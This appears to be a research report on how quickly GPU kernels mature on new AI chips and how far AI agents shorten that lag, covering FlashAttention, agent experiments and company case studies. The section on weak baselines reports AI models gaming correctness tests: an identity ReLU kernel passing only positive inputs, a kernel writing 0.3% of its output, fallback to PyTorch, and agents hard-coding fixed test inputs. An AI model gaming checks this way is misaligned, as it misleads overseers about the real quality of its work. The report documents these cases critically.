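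The developers rebuilt FlashAttention-3's alternation between two tiles around Blackwell's new "tensor memory". Each processing block has 256 KB of it, and the matrix units write their results there. On the H100, those results took up space in registers, the small storage next to the arithmetic units, and this limited how much work could overlap. In the new pipeline, each tile's softmax has its own group of threads, and the two groups take turns using the exponential unit. A separate group rescales the running output so that the softmax groups don't have to wait for that step.

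The kernel also computes 10–25% of the exponentials in software. It splits each exponential into two factors, for example:

2^3.5 = 2^3 × 2^0.5

The whole-number power is easy to compute, because a floating-point number stores its power of two in separate bits that the program can change. For the fraction, the kernel evaluates a cubic polynomial on the chip's ordinary multiply-and-add circuits. The polynomial's largest relative error is about 600 times that of the hardware unit. But rounding the result to BF16 introduces an error more than 40 times as large as the polynomial's, so the final accuracy is almost the same as with the hardware unit. Moving more of the exponentials to software could slow the kernel down, since the polynomial needs extra registers.

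Another change skips most of the rescaling in the running softmax. The original method rescales its totals, O and ℓ, whenever it finds a larger score. FlashAttention-4 rescales them only if the new score would shrink them by a factor of more than 256, and otherwise keeps the old reference value. The result stays correct because both totals use the same reference, which cancels when O is divided by ℓ.

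When computing gradients, pairs of processing blocks share one input of each matrix product, so each block loads only half of it. This lowers the shared-memory time from 3,328 to 2,688 cycles, within 5% of the time the matrix products take.

Some of this work may also help with the next chip. The developers wrote the kernel in a Python-based language, which cut the main kernel's compile time from 55 seconds to 2.5, so an engineer or an AI system can test many more variants per day.

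### What survived

The history suggests that an improvement is a ceiling gain if it still helps on the next chip and raises the best performance that tuning could achieve there.

These chips still need tiling and the running softmax. Without them, attention writes each entry of the score matrix S and the softmax matrix P to memory once and reads it back once, which moves 8 bytes per pair of tokens in a 16-bit format. The matrix products need 512 operations per pair if queries, keys and values have 128 numbers each. That is 64 operations per byte, far fewer than these chips need to stay busy. The following table shows this report's own calculation of the resulting speed limit for long texts, in trillions of operations per second. For the H100, it uses Shah and colleagues' result of 661 at this vector size instead of their overall best of 740.

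| Chip | Limit without tiling | Achieved with tiling |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 128 (41% of peak) | 230 |
| H100 | 214 (22%) | 661 |
| B200 | 512 (23%) | 1,613 |

The middle column is the upper limit for untiled attention, however well it is tuned. The tiled kernels reached 1.8 times that limit on the A100 and about 3.1 times on the two later chips. The idea of tiling carried over from one chip to the next, and it became more valuable as arithmetic speed grew faster than memory bandwidth.

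*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of efficient attention methods, objects that FlashAttention's speedups depend on particular hardware, because its tiles have to fit into on-chip memory, whose size varies between generations. Engineers do have to retune the tile sizes, but the method is more general. Dao and colleagues show that its main-memory traffic is proportional to N²d²/M, where N is the number of tokens, d the length of each query and M the size of the on-chip memory. They also prove that no exact method can improve on this growth rate for every memory size, so there is no second saving of comparable size to find in main-memory traffic.

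Other parts of the kernel fared differently.

| Part | First version | On other chips | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling and running softmax | FlashAttention | Kept | Higher ceiling |
| Splitting long texts over processing blocks | FlashAttention-2 | Kept | Higher mature efficiency |
| Starting the longest tasks first | FlashAttention-4 | Also helps the H100's generation | Higher mature efficiency |
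| Overlapping softmax with matrix products | FlashAttention-3 | Plan kept, pipeline rebuilt | Mostly a shorter lag |
| Instructions, memory layouts, tile sizes | Every version | Rebuilt | Shorter lag |
| Software exponentials | FlashAttention-4 | Depends on the chip | Borderline |

Starting the longest tasks first is a scheduling rule from the 1960s. It keeps some processing blocks from finishing early and waiting for the rest. Zadouri and colleagues measured gains of 4–14% from it on an H200, a chip of the H100's generation, and added it to FlashAttention-3. An idea can therefore stay useful across chip generations without raising the performance ceiling. Better scheduling removes idle time, so its gains end when no idle time is left.

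Some of the pipeline design also carried over. *Sim-FA* (2026), which describes a simulator for this kind of kernel, notes that FlashAttention-4 keeps FlashAttention-3's plan of giving different threads different jobs. But engineers had to rework where each intermediate result was stored and when each step could begin. An AI that did this work well would shorten the lag, even without new ideas about attention.

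### Software exponentials as a borderline case

On the B200, FlashAttention-4 raises the ceiling for 16-bit attention by computing exponentials in software, which lets the chip compute more of them per cycle than its special unit can. On later chips, Nvidia in effect fixed this problem in hardware. Stashuk and colleagues note that on the B300 exponentials take only half as long as the matrix products, so replacing them in software helps less. Nvidia's figures for Rubin imply the same ratio in 16-bit formats.

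With smaller number formats, the exponentials can again take longer than the matrix products. *MpFA* (Deng, Fang and Dong, 2026) adapted FlashAttention-4 to use 4-bit numbers for the first matrix product and 8-bit numbers for the second. This cut the matrix products for one tile from 1,024 cycles to 384 on a data-center Blackwell chip. Even the B300 needs 512 cycles for that tile's exponentials, so computing exponentials in software could help.

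Whether the technique is useful thus depends on the ratio between two hardware speeds, which can rise or fall. It adds something lasting to what kernel engineers know, but unlike tiling, it doesn't raise performance on every later chip.

### The Blackwell kernels of late 2026

Deng and colleagues' results also show that a higher peak may speed up the whole kernel much less than it speeds up the matrix products. The time for the matrix products fell by 63%, but the total fell by only 28%, from 1,707 to 1,235 cycles. Softmax now took 595 cycles, more than the matrix products. By their accounting, the original kernel would be only 2.5 times as fast even if the matrix products took no time.

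Using 4-bit numbers for both matrix products was at first 13% slower than BF16 in testing, although in theory the products themselves should run four times as fast. The second product's input comes straight from the softmax, so the kernel has to find a scale for every 16 weights, convert the weights and move them from tensor memory to shared memory. All of this extra work runs on the part of the chip that was already the bottleneck.

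*Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* describes a way around much of this for inference. A 4-bit weight can take only eight non-negative values before scaling, so it is wasteful to compute an accurate exponential and then round it to one of those values. For most scores, the kernel instead uses a simple linear function to choose among the eight values directly. It reached 2.13 times the BF16 speed on favorable workloads on a GB200. The gain did not carry over to training. Every tested run with 4-bit weights and values diverged, and the distributed runs went back to 8-bit numbers for both.

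For BF16, Stashuk and colleagues simplified the running softmax further. Any reference value cancels in the final division, so their kernel for attention without masking uses one fixed value throughout and never rescales. A badly chosen value can make the exponentials overflow. Language models usually mask later tokens so that each token attends only to itself and earlier ones. For masked attention, the kernel takes its reference value from the first tile, checks the numbers, and recomputes the tile with the older method if necessary.

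Together with other changes, this made their kernel 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average over 24 tests. The forward computation became 13% faster without masking and 1.5% slower with it. Removing the rescaling should still help on the B300, unlike most of the work on exponentials. The kernel arrived at least half a year after FlashAttention-4, so these small gains suggest that 16-bit attention on the B200 is close to mature.

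### Limits of a single kernel

Few kernels get as much expert attention as FlashAttention-4, whose developers came from Princeton, Meta, Colfax Research, Nvidia and Together AI. The Triton version they compared it with was 2.1 to 2.7 times slower in forward tests, even though it used B200-specific instructions. That puts the Triton version at very roughly 26–34% of peak, and a less important kernel might stay at such a level until the chip is obsolete. AI tuning would raise that kernel's mature efficiency, because no human expert would have optimized it.

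Simpler kernels may lose less efficiency when a new chip arrives. Many operations only add or scale numbers, and memory bandwidth limits them on every generation. Attention is unusual because it has two matrix products with a chain of slower steps between them, so it is especially sensitive to changes in the relative speeds of the chip's parts.

The effect on a complete workload varies just as much. In Dao's tests on a model of 1.3 billion parameters, training with FlashAttention-2 was 4% faster than with the original on texts of about 2,000 tokens and 29% faster on texts of about 8,000, although the kernel itself had roughly doubled in speed. Deng and colleagues found that, with a text of 128,000 tokens, attention took up 72.5% of the chip's time while a Llama model processed its input and 91.4% while it generated its answer. But much of AI companies' computing time goes to shorter texts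 and to other kernels. AI agents have already beaten FlashAttention-4, as the next section describes, but they may produce larger gains on code that no expert team has spent a year tuning.

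## Experiments in which AI agents optimize kernels

Nvidia built the agent that beat FlashAttention-4. An agent in this sense is a language model that works in a loop, editing files, running programs and reading documentation until it reaches a goal. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) let the agent work on a B200 attention kernel for seven days without human help. It used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had access to Nvidia's programming guides, the Blackwell specifications and the source code of FlashAttention-4. A test program rejected incorrect kernels and measured the speed of the others.

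### A week on an expert-tuned kernel

The agent explored more than 500 directions and kept 40 successive versions. With later tokens masked, the final kernel was 5.0–10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 0.4–3.5% faster than cuDNN. Without masking, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN on long texts, with no measurable difference on shorter ones. Its best speed was 1,668 trillion operations per second, or 74% of the B200's peak, compared with 71% for FlashAttention-4's best published result.

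Speed rose in a few jumps with long plateaus between them. The largest gain that Chen and colleagues analyze came from changing the running softmax. Version 19 of the kernel checked whether the running totals needed rescaling and skipped the step if they didn't, but the threads had to wait for each other at every check. Version 20 always rescaled, multiplying by 1 when nothing had changed, which made attention 8.1% faster without masking and 1.6% faster with it. Later the agent moved a few registers from a group of threads that had some to spare to one that was running out, which gained 2.1% without masking and almost nothing with it.

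These changes raise mature efficiency because they remove waiting time without changing the algorithm, but the gains are small. In a broader test of 80 combinations of batch size, text length and masking, most of which the agent had never tuned for, the kernel was 3.0% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average and slower in six cases. Human experts were also still finding small gains, for example with Stashuk and colleagues' simplified softmax.

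The agent then took about 30 minutes to adapt its kernel to grouped-query attention, a variant in which several queries share the same keys and values. The adapted kernel was up to 9.3% faster than FlashAttention-4. A little over a year earlier, agents had failed at a similar task. In early 2025, the research group METR tested agents on an H100 for *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* and found that they couldn't adapt FlashAttention-2 to new constraints. The kernels written with OpenAI's o3-mini were 1.8 times as fast as plain PyTorch code, and the best results from any model were twice as fast. Most researchers write AI models in the PyTorch framework, but plain PyTorch code is far slower than what large AI companies run.

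Agents still don't reliably beat the best expert kernels. *JustGoal* (2026) describes a later agent whose kernels were faster than the best earlier agent-written ones on five of nine operations. But on FlashAttention-4's forward computation, its kernel ran at only 0.77 times the speed of the open-source kernel, while the kernel from Nvidia's agent ran at 1.18 times that speed in the same comparison. In H100 tests that averaged 11 hours per kernel, Nvidia's agent beat the mature reference implementation of one attention variant on only 10.5% of test cases.

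### The same agent on less-tuned kernels

Chen and colleagues gave the agent five other kernels, each with an expert-written baseline. The table also includes the original attention result for comparison. Figures marked "up to" are best cases, and the others are averages or typical values.

| Kernel | Chip | Baseline | Agent's time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | B200 | FlashAttention-4 | 7 days | up to 1.105 |
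| Triangle attention | B300 | Nvidia's cuEquivariance | 7 days | about 1.05 |
| Grouped 4-bit matrix products | B200 | OpenAI's Triton kernel | 24 hours | 1.10 |
| Sparse attention | B200 | MiniMax's kernel | 24 hours | 1.49 |
| 8-bit mixture-of-experts layer | B200 | FlashInfer-Bench | 24 hours | 1.60 |
| Gated DeltaNet | B300 | Flash Linear Attention | 7 days | up to 4.1 |

The two kernels on the B300 make the clearest comparison, because the agent, the chip and the time limit were the same. Nvidia itself had optimized triangle attention, an operation from the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2, and the agent gained about 5% at every size. The baseline for Gated DeltaNet, a recent alternative to standard attention, comes from an open-source library, and the agent cut the time for one workload from 1.785 milliseconds to 0.435. The operations differ in other ways, but Gated DeltaNet's less-tuned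 baseline probably explains most of the difference in gains.

### Twelve days on an unfamiliar chip

Language models have trained on years of public code and documentation for Nvidia's chips. FuriosaAI's RNGD chip has very little of either, and programmers write its kernels in furiosa-opt, a recent language based on Rust. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) describes a group of agents that entered a competition to speed up three RNGD kernels in September 2026. The agents used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and up to 36 agents worked at once over 12 days.

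To learn the chip, the agents first summarized the language's manual and checked each of the summary's 716 citations against it. The manual fully supported 683, and the agents corrected the other 33.

Then they measured what wasn't in the manual, using small programs that each tested one property of the hardware. The RNGD has two clusters of processing units, and one program, for example, loaded the same 15.7 MB of weights with one cluster and then with both. Two clusters were only 1.47 times as fast as one, so they had to be sharing some part of the memory system. The agents learned from this how fast the chip could load weights in practice, and the final kernels divide the loading between the clusters accordingly.

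The agents also kept a list of what the compiler accepts and rejects. Whenever it rejected a kernel, they recorded the forbidden construction and the exact error message so that other agents could look them up. The list grew to 141 rules. When the organizers released a new compiler halfway through, the agents put the forbidden constructions back into their kernels to see which ones still failed. They confirmed 78 rules, rewrote 16 and dropped 2, but couldn't settle the other 45.

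With this knowledge, some agents proposed new designs for a whole kernel and others tried single changes to the best version so far. Each team could run only two jobs at a time on the chip, each for at most 70 seconds. The agents therefore discarded weak designs before running them and, late in the competition, accepted a change only after repeated comparisons on the chip.

The three kernels process one token at a time for Google's language model Gemma 4 12B, so the main limit is how fast the chip can load the weights. Chun estimated the minimum running time from measurements of programs that only loaded the weights. The table gives running times as multiples of that minimum.

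| Kernel | Organizers' version | Agents' version | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 4.6 | 1.22 | 3.75 |
| Attention output | 14.0 | 1.25 | 11.17 |
| Feed-forward block | 21.3 | 1.11 | 19.16 |

The geometric mean of the speedups is 9.29. On average, the kernels went from 9% of the attainable speed to 84%. The agents' kernels all ended up close to the minimum time, so the speedups differ mainly because the organizers' kernels started at very different distances from it. If the organizers' kernels had taken only twice the minimum time, the same final kernels would have counted as a speedup of about 1.7.

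The study can't show how much the learning phase contributed, because Chun never ran the agents without it.

### How familiar the chip is

Other experiments suggest that this kind of preparation matters a lot. In *Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to write the same kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language, and in Ascend C, the language for Huawei's AI chips. With four attempts per task, GPT-5.2 wrote correct kernels for 92% of the single operations in CUDA but only 14% in Ascend C. For tasks that combined several operations, its success rate was 90% in CUDA and 2% in Ascend C.

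Zheng and colleagues then gave the model a memory of its own successes and failures, which it could consult across tasks. With 30 attempts per kernel, this raised the share of correct kernels to 83%, compared with 11% for independent attempts. The model stayed the same, so the improvement came from practice with the language.

Good documentation can have a similar effect. *JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on Google's TPU v6e, which has much less public kernel code than Nvidia's chips. Adding selected documentation and examples to the prompt raised the share of correct attempts from 5.8% to 37.3%. On Nvidia hardware, by contrast, removing the documentation made the kernels written by Chen and colleagues' agent only 2% slower in one test and 14% slower in another. The agents and models differed, but the documentation probably mattered less on Nvidia hardware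 because the model had already learned most of its content in training.

*KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how agents cope when hardware changes. It used Arm processors, which are general-purpose rather than AI chips. Their designers have added new groups of instructions over the years. On SVE, an established group, the best agent's kernels ran 2.7 times as fast as those in a widely used open-source library, but only 0.70 times as fast as kernels that Arm's own engineers had tuned by hand. On the newer SME2, which works on two-dimensional blocks of numbers and needs a different style of programming, the agents' kernels were far slower than the expert ones.

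In another test, Huang and colleagues kept the processor the same and let the agent use more and more of its instructions. The newer instructions brought no benefit to GPT-5.6-luna, one of the weaker models they tested, which reached 1.11 times the reference speed with the oldest instructions, 0.95 times with SVE added and 1.10 times with SVE2 as well.

This casts doubt on the idea that agents will make every new chip fully useful within weeks, because a maturity lag arises when the old way of programming no longer works well. But Huang and colleagues' agents could compile, test or inspect their code only 40 times per kernel, while Chun's had 12 days and stronger models. The two results are consistent if agents can learn unfamiliar hardware but need a lot of trial and error.

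### Results as a share of the limit

A speedup depends on the quality of the first kernel as well as the final one. In *AccelOpt*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore also report speed as a share of what the hardware could achieve. Their system optimizes kernels for Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. For each kernel, they calculate the shortest possible run time, which is the time needed to move its data or the time needed to do its arithmetic, whichever is longer.

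In each round, one model proposes changes, another writes the code and a third notes what worked. The system keeps the six best kernels and starts the next round from them. Over 16 rounds, it raised the average for 14 kernels from 49% to 61% of the limit on Trainium 1 and from 45% to 59% on Trainium 2. Most of the starting kernels came from Amazon's compiler.

The next table lists these results and the others with a known limit, ordered by starting point. The last Trainium kernel is a convolution (an image-processing operation) from a Stanford course.

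| Chip and kernel | Start | End | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, attention | 71% | 74% | 1.03 |
| Trainium 1, average of 14 | 49% | 61% | 1.24 |
| Trainium 2, average of 14 | 45% | 59% | 1.31 |
| Trainium, Mamba block | 28% | 55% | 1.92 |
| RNGD, queries, keys and values | 22% | 82% | 3.75 |
| Trainium, position encoding | 21% | 30% | 1.40 |
| Trainium, convolution | 10% | 49% | 5.1 |
| RNGD, attention output | 7% | 80% | 11.2 |
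| RNGD, feed-forward block | 5% | 90% | 19.2 |

The limits aren't quite comparable. The B200's limit is peak throughput, Trainium's is a theoretical minimum time, and the RNGD's is a measured minimum time, which is easier to approach.

The speedups grow almost steadily down the table, partly because a kernel already at 71% of its limit can't become twice as fast. The final levels are more informative, because the two kernels that started lowest ended among the highest. That wouldn't have happened if agents could only improve the code they started from by a modest percentage.

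But a kernel that starts out inefficient doesn't always improve much. The position-encoding kernel went from 21% to only 30%. Another Trainium kernel hardly improved because its matrices were too small to fill the chip's matrix unit. Zhang and colleagues found that progress on two other kernels stopped at about 82% and 83% of the limit, where little was left to gain.

### A shorter lag or a higher mature level

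The experiments are better evidence that agents shorten the lag than that they raise mature efficiency. The RNGD agents took badly tuned kernels to roughly the level of mature ones in 12 days, as expected if agents mainly shorten the lag. On B200 kernels that experts had already tuned for months, agents beat the experts by a few percent, but the margin should be wide if agents mainly raise mature efficiency.

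For the less-tuned kernels in between, the agent's effect depends on what people would have done without AI. If engineers would have written a fast Gated DeltaNet kernel for the B300 a year later, the agent shortened the lag. If nobody would ever have written one, the agent raised that kernel's mature efficiency. The second case is probably common for minor kernels, which agents are cheap enough to tune. One version of Zhang and colleagues' system cost $139 in model fees for all 14 kernels. METR calculated in 2025 that optimizing a piece of plain PyTorch code with o3-mini paid for itself after 27 hours of use on an H100.

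The pattern also has a simpler explanation, which is that badly tuned kernels leave more room for improvement. A human expert would gain more on them too, even if the lag stayed the same. To show that agents shorten the lag, an experiment has to show that they find the improvements sooner than people would have.

### How long people would take

None of these studies timed human experts on the same task. Chen and colleagues write that FlashAttention-4 and the cuDNN kernel each took months of manual work, while their agent needed a week. But the agent could read FlashAttention-4's source code, so its week was in addition to the months spent on that kernel.

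In Chun's competition, the agents' entry was in 7th place among 79 teams on the public leaderboard, and the teams in 6th and 8th place were within 0.4% of it. At least six teams therefore did about as well or better. Chun doesn't describe how they worked, and some of them may have used agents too. This rough comparison shows that the agents were competitive, but not that they were faster than expert engineers.

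Of these experiments, a hiring test at Anthropic most closely matches the time given to people and AI. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes the test, in which applicants optimize a program for a simulated AI chip. About 1,000 people took the original four-hour version, and Claude Opus 4 did better than almost all of them in the same time. Hume then made the task harder and cut the limit to two hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result. The applicant who achieved that result had made heavy use of an earlier Claude.

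Claude Opus 4.5 reduced the program to 1,790 clock cycles in an ordinary two-hour session, 1,487 after 11.5 hours and eventually 1,363 in an improved setup. Hume reports that the fastest human solution, written with unlimited time, was still substantially better than anything Claude had achieved at that point. In these tests the agent found a good solution quickly but did not match the best person, which again looks more like a shorter lag than a higher mature level. The models are now several versions old, so people may no longer be ahead.

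During one session, Claude stopped early after concluding that memory bandwidth ruled out further progress. When Hume told it how few cycles were achievable, it found a way around the bottleneck. Most human applicants had given up at the same point. Having the true limit may therefore keep an agent searching for longer, which is a practical reason to measure that limit first, as Chun's agents did.

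People and agents working together may do better than either alone. According to *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), human-assisted agents beat fully autonomous ones on every kernel in a contest based on the FlashInfer library, though the contest didn't isolate what the people contributed.

### Weak baselines and shortcuts

Many reported speedups are inflated because they are measured against unrealistically slow code. In an extreme example, *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists speedups of about 8,700 to 21,400 times over a PyTorch reference. These figures are so high mostly because the reference is slow.

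KernelBench is the standard set of 250 tasks for AI-written kernels. When *KernelBench* (2025) introduced it, models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks. By 2026, GPT-5.5's kernels appeared to be 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, then switched on a standard PyTorch setting that lets the chip's matrix units work on 32-bit numbers, and added hidden tests. The average fell to 0.88 times PyTorch's speed. The model had only five independent attempts at each task and got no feedback, so an agent that could test and revise its code would probably do better.

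The hidden tests were necessary because models find shortcuts. One of GPT-5.5's tasks was ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs were positive, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged and scored a 374-fold speedup. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports a kernel with a 283-fold speedup that had written only 0.3% of its output. The correct values were so close to zero that the test accepted the unwritten output as rounding errors.

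A model can also pass correctness tests without writing a new kernel. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) reports that Qwen3.7-Max passed 84.8% of the correctness tests but used the required kernel language in only 43.8% of cases. In the other cases, it relied on existing PyTorch functions.

Chun's agents cheated as well. The competition at first used fixed test inputs, and the agents built some of those values, such as the token's position in the text, into their kernels. Chun initially allowed this to see how far it could raise the score. Six of the 10 shortcuts would have failed once the organizers varied the inputs, and Chun eventually banned all 10. The final kernels, which have a speedup of 9.29, don't use any of these shortcuts.

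These problems affect some results more than others. Chen and colleagues compared their attention kernel with the best expert code available and tested it on many new inputs, so their gains of a few percent are fairly reliable. The RNGD speedups are less reliable, because the organizers wrote the baselines for a competition and may have left plenty of room for improvement. The final distance from the minimum doesn't depend on the baseline, so it is better evidence of what the agents can do.

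### From one kernel to a whole model

How much a faster kernel helps a whole model depends on its share of the running time. Agarwal and colleagues write the total saving as:

time saved = Σ s × (1 − 1/σ)

Here s is the share of running time that one operation takes, and σ is that operation's speedup. The median speedup among GPT-5.6's verified successes was 1.235 times. A speedup of that size saves about 8% of total running time if the operation takes 40% of it, but only 0.6% if the operation takes 3%.

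Agarwal and colleagues then measured these shares on A100s. A language model with 70 billion parameters spent 86% of its time in matrix and attention kernels that experts had already optimized, and only 8.9% in kernels that an AI could plausibly improve. Even if the improvable kernels took no time, the model would run only about 10% faster. With the speedups that GPT-5.6 achieved, they expect savings of 1–2.5% for language models. A recommendation model spent 58% of its time in improvable kernels, and they expect savings of almost 9% for that model.

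Chipmakers often provide good matrix kernels early, which may limit how much agents can improve them on a new chip, even though they haven't had years of tuning. Tschand and colleagues found that Google's compiler alone reached about 79% of the TPU v6e's peak on a large matrix multiplication, and expert kernels were no faster. But for one type of attention, expert kernels were up to 16 times as fast as the compiler's. Agents may therefore be able to shorten the lag mostly in attention, mixture-of-experts layers and other complex operations.

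Agents' kernels have produced small to moderate speedups in tests on complete models. *Ask, Don't Equip* cites the FastKernels benchmark, in which agents' kernels were several times as fast as the ones they replaced but made whole models at most 1.25 times as fast. Huang and colleagues reported larger gains on Arm processors, where agent-written kernels made two language models 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast at reading their input. None of these experiments covers a large training run, in which chips also spend much of their time exchanging data.

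### An experiment that would measure the lag

A direct test would give agents and human experts the same kernels to optimize on a new chip, starting the day it becomes available, and measure how long each takes to reach a fixed share of the attainable limit, such as 80%. Chun's three kernels all reached that level, and the best Trainium kernels stopped only slightly above it.

The limit on each kernel's speed has to be settled first. Peak throughput is too optimistic a limit for most kernels, so a separate team could measure the chip's sustained speeds with small test programs, as Chun's agents did, and calculate the shortest possible time for each kernel. Everyone would get these figures, so that nobody stops too early because they wrongly think a kernel can't run faster.

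The experiment should have at least three groups: agents alone, experts without AI, and experts with AI. All of them should get the same documentation, the same amount of time on the chip and the same kernels for older chips, but they should not see each other's code. The chip would have to be newer than the models' training data, because otherwise the agents might remember published solutions. The fall from 92% to 14% on Ascend C shows how much familiarity can matter.

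The kernels should include matrix multiplication, attention, a mixture-of-experts layer, communication between chips and some minor operations that experts usually neglect. Tests with hidden and varied inputs would catch shortcuts. The organizers would also put each group's kernels into a complete model once a month, because the gain in the whole model is what matters.

Each group would produce a curve of performance over time, and the experiment should continue until all the curves are flat. Their shapes would then distinguish the three kinds of gain.

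| Result | Kind of gain |
|---|---|
| Agents reach 80% sooner, and all groups level off at the same height | Shorter lag |
| Agents take as long as experts but level off higher | Higher mature efficiency |
| A group beats the calculated limit with a method that needs less arithmetic or data movement | Higher ceiling |

The results could also be mixed. Agents might reach 80% in two weeks and stay there while experts slowly climb to 90%, as in Hume's test. In that case a company would do best to start with agents and bring in experts later.

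Such an experiment would be expensive but not unrealistic. *FastKernels* (2026) used 6,914 agent-hours to compare several agents, and it notes that a recent contest gave teams 13 weeks for five kernels. Expert time would probably cost more than the agents, and few engineers are good enough to make the comparison fair. Getting the chips may be the hardest part, because the first units of a new design are scarce. If both groups spend most of their time waiting for a chip, the experiment would mainly measure waiting time, so it should record hours on the chip as well as calendar time.

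An experiment on one chip would show whether agents are faster than experts today. To find out whether the lag is shrinking, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on the next chip with the AI models available then, using the same kernels and the same 80% threshold.

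## Reports from companies that use AI-written kernels

Companies that run AI-written kernels know how long each one took to write and how much it sped up real work, but they mostly publish selected before-and-after comparisons. One that Google published in May 2025 is among the most informative because it gave both the speedup of a single kernel and the effect on a whole training run.

### A 23% faster kernel and a 1% shorter training run

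AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that Google DeepMind built around its Gemini models. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores the results. The system then samples earlier programs from a database, uses language models to change them, and compiles and scores the new versions. The best correct ones go back into the database for the next round (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

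Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a matrix multiplication kernel for training Gemini. The kernel cuts each large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the tile size, without changing the arithmetic. Google's engineers collected shapes from real uses of the kernel, then used half to guide the search and the other half to test the rule. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the new rule made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

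Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, explains the gap between the two figures. If one part of a program takes a share p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The term 1 − p is the time for everything else, which stays the same. In the previous section, Agarwal and colleagues' formula for the time saved applies the same rule to several kernels at once.

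Google doesn't give the kernel's share of training time, but it can be calculated from the two figures. A kernel that is 1.23 times as fast takes 18.7% less time, so a 1% saving means that the kernel took up about 5.3% of the run. Even a kernel that took no time would have saved only about 5.3%. The table shows how much the share matters.

| Kernel's share of running time | Time saved if 1.23 times as fast | If twice as fast | If it took no time |
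|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 1% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 25% | 50% |

A 1% saving is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it does little to speed up AI progress. If effective compute grows tenfold every two years, as in the simplest version of Davidson's takeoff model, 1% equals about three days of growth.

Google DeepMind also reports a speedup of up to 32.5% for a FlashAttention kernel on GPUs, but gives no figure for a whole model. A third result is a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which "continuously recovers" 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. This means the same 0.7% every day, so it is a level effect, like the 1% cut in training time.

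Other companies have gained much more from the same tool. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, sped up the training and use of its molecular models about fourfold. Some of these gains may come from changes to the models rather than to kernels. Still, they fit the pattern in the experiments with Nvidia's agent, which produced the largest speedups on code that experts had tuned least.

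### Missing kernels at Meta

Meta needs an enormous number of kernels because its advertising systems use more than 1,500 models, which run on Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and Meta's own chip, MTIA. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimize one kernel for one platform. New hardware generations arrive every 12–18 months and make much of that work obsolete.

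Meta uses its agent KernelEvolve for this work in production. The agent uses language models to generate candidate kernels, compares their output with PyTorch's, measures their speed and decides from the results which candidates to develop further. The language models' training data included no public code for MTIA, so the agent looks up the chip's rules and code examples in an internal knowledge base. The RNGD agents in the previous section had to build a similar resource of their own.

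Meta reports that KernelEvolve cut development time from weeks to hours and that its kernels are competitive with expert-written ones. In one test, the agent wrote correct kernels for 160 standard operations on all three kinds of chip. In production, its kernels were 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch versions. The 17-fold gain was for a normalization step on MTIA, where the PyTorch version was probably poorly optimized. As in the experiments, comparisons with PyTorch are weak evidence of mature efficiency.

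A missing kernel can be worse than a slow one. More than 200 kinds of operation prepare data for Meta's ad-ranking models, and if a chip lacks a kernel for just one of them, a model that needs it can't run entirely on that chip. Meta must then prepare the data on separate CPU servers or postpone the launch. For one production model on MTIA, adding a tier of CPU servers raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds, close to the 100-millisecond limit for ads.

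Nelson and Phelps's first model fits this situation well, because the chip is of little use for running an AI model until the lag is over. A correct kernel of mediocre speed is enough to end it, so AI can shorten this kind of lag without writing better kernels than experts do.

### AMD's and Databricks' own accounts

AMD has used Amdahl's law to choose which kernels to optimize. Its agent, described in *GEAK v4* (2026), first measures where a running model spends its time. It then tries different settings and existing alternative kernels, and writes new code only for kernels that could speed up the whole model. In AMD's example, making a kernel that takes 2% of the running time five times as fast would save 1.6% of the total. If the main matrix kernel took 60% of the time, making it 1.15 times as fast would save 7.8%.

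The agent ranks kernels by their share of the running time multiplied by the achievable speedup, which can put them in the wrong order. A kernel that takes 60% of the time and cannot be made faster scores 0.6, while one that takes 10% and could become five times as fast scores 0.5, although only the second could save any time. Amdahl's law implies multiplying the share by 1 − 1/s instead, where s is the speedup, which would rank the second kernel first.

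AMD tested the agent on complete models, with these results.

| Model | Chip | Main change | Increase in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | MI300X | Matrix kernel moved from Triton to AMD's FlyDSL | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | MI300X | Matrix kernel moved from Triton to AMD's CK library | 60% |
| MiniMax-M3 | MI355X | New sparse attention code in Triton | 42% |
| Kimi K2.6 | MI300 | New mixture-of-experts code in Triton | 25% |

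A 96% increase in throughput means each token takes 49% less time. If the matrix kernel accounts for the entire gain, it must have taken at least 49% of the running time, compared with about 5% for Google's kernel.

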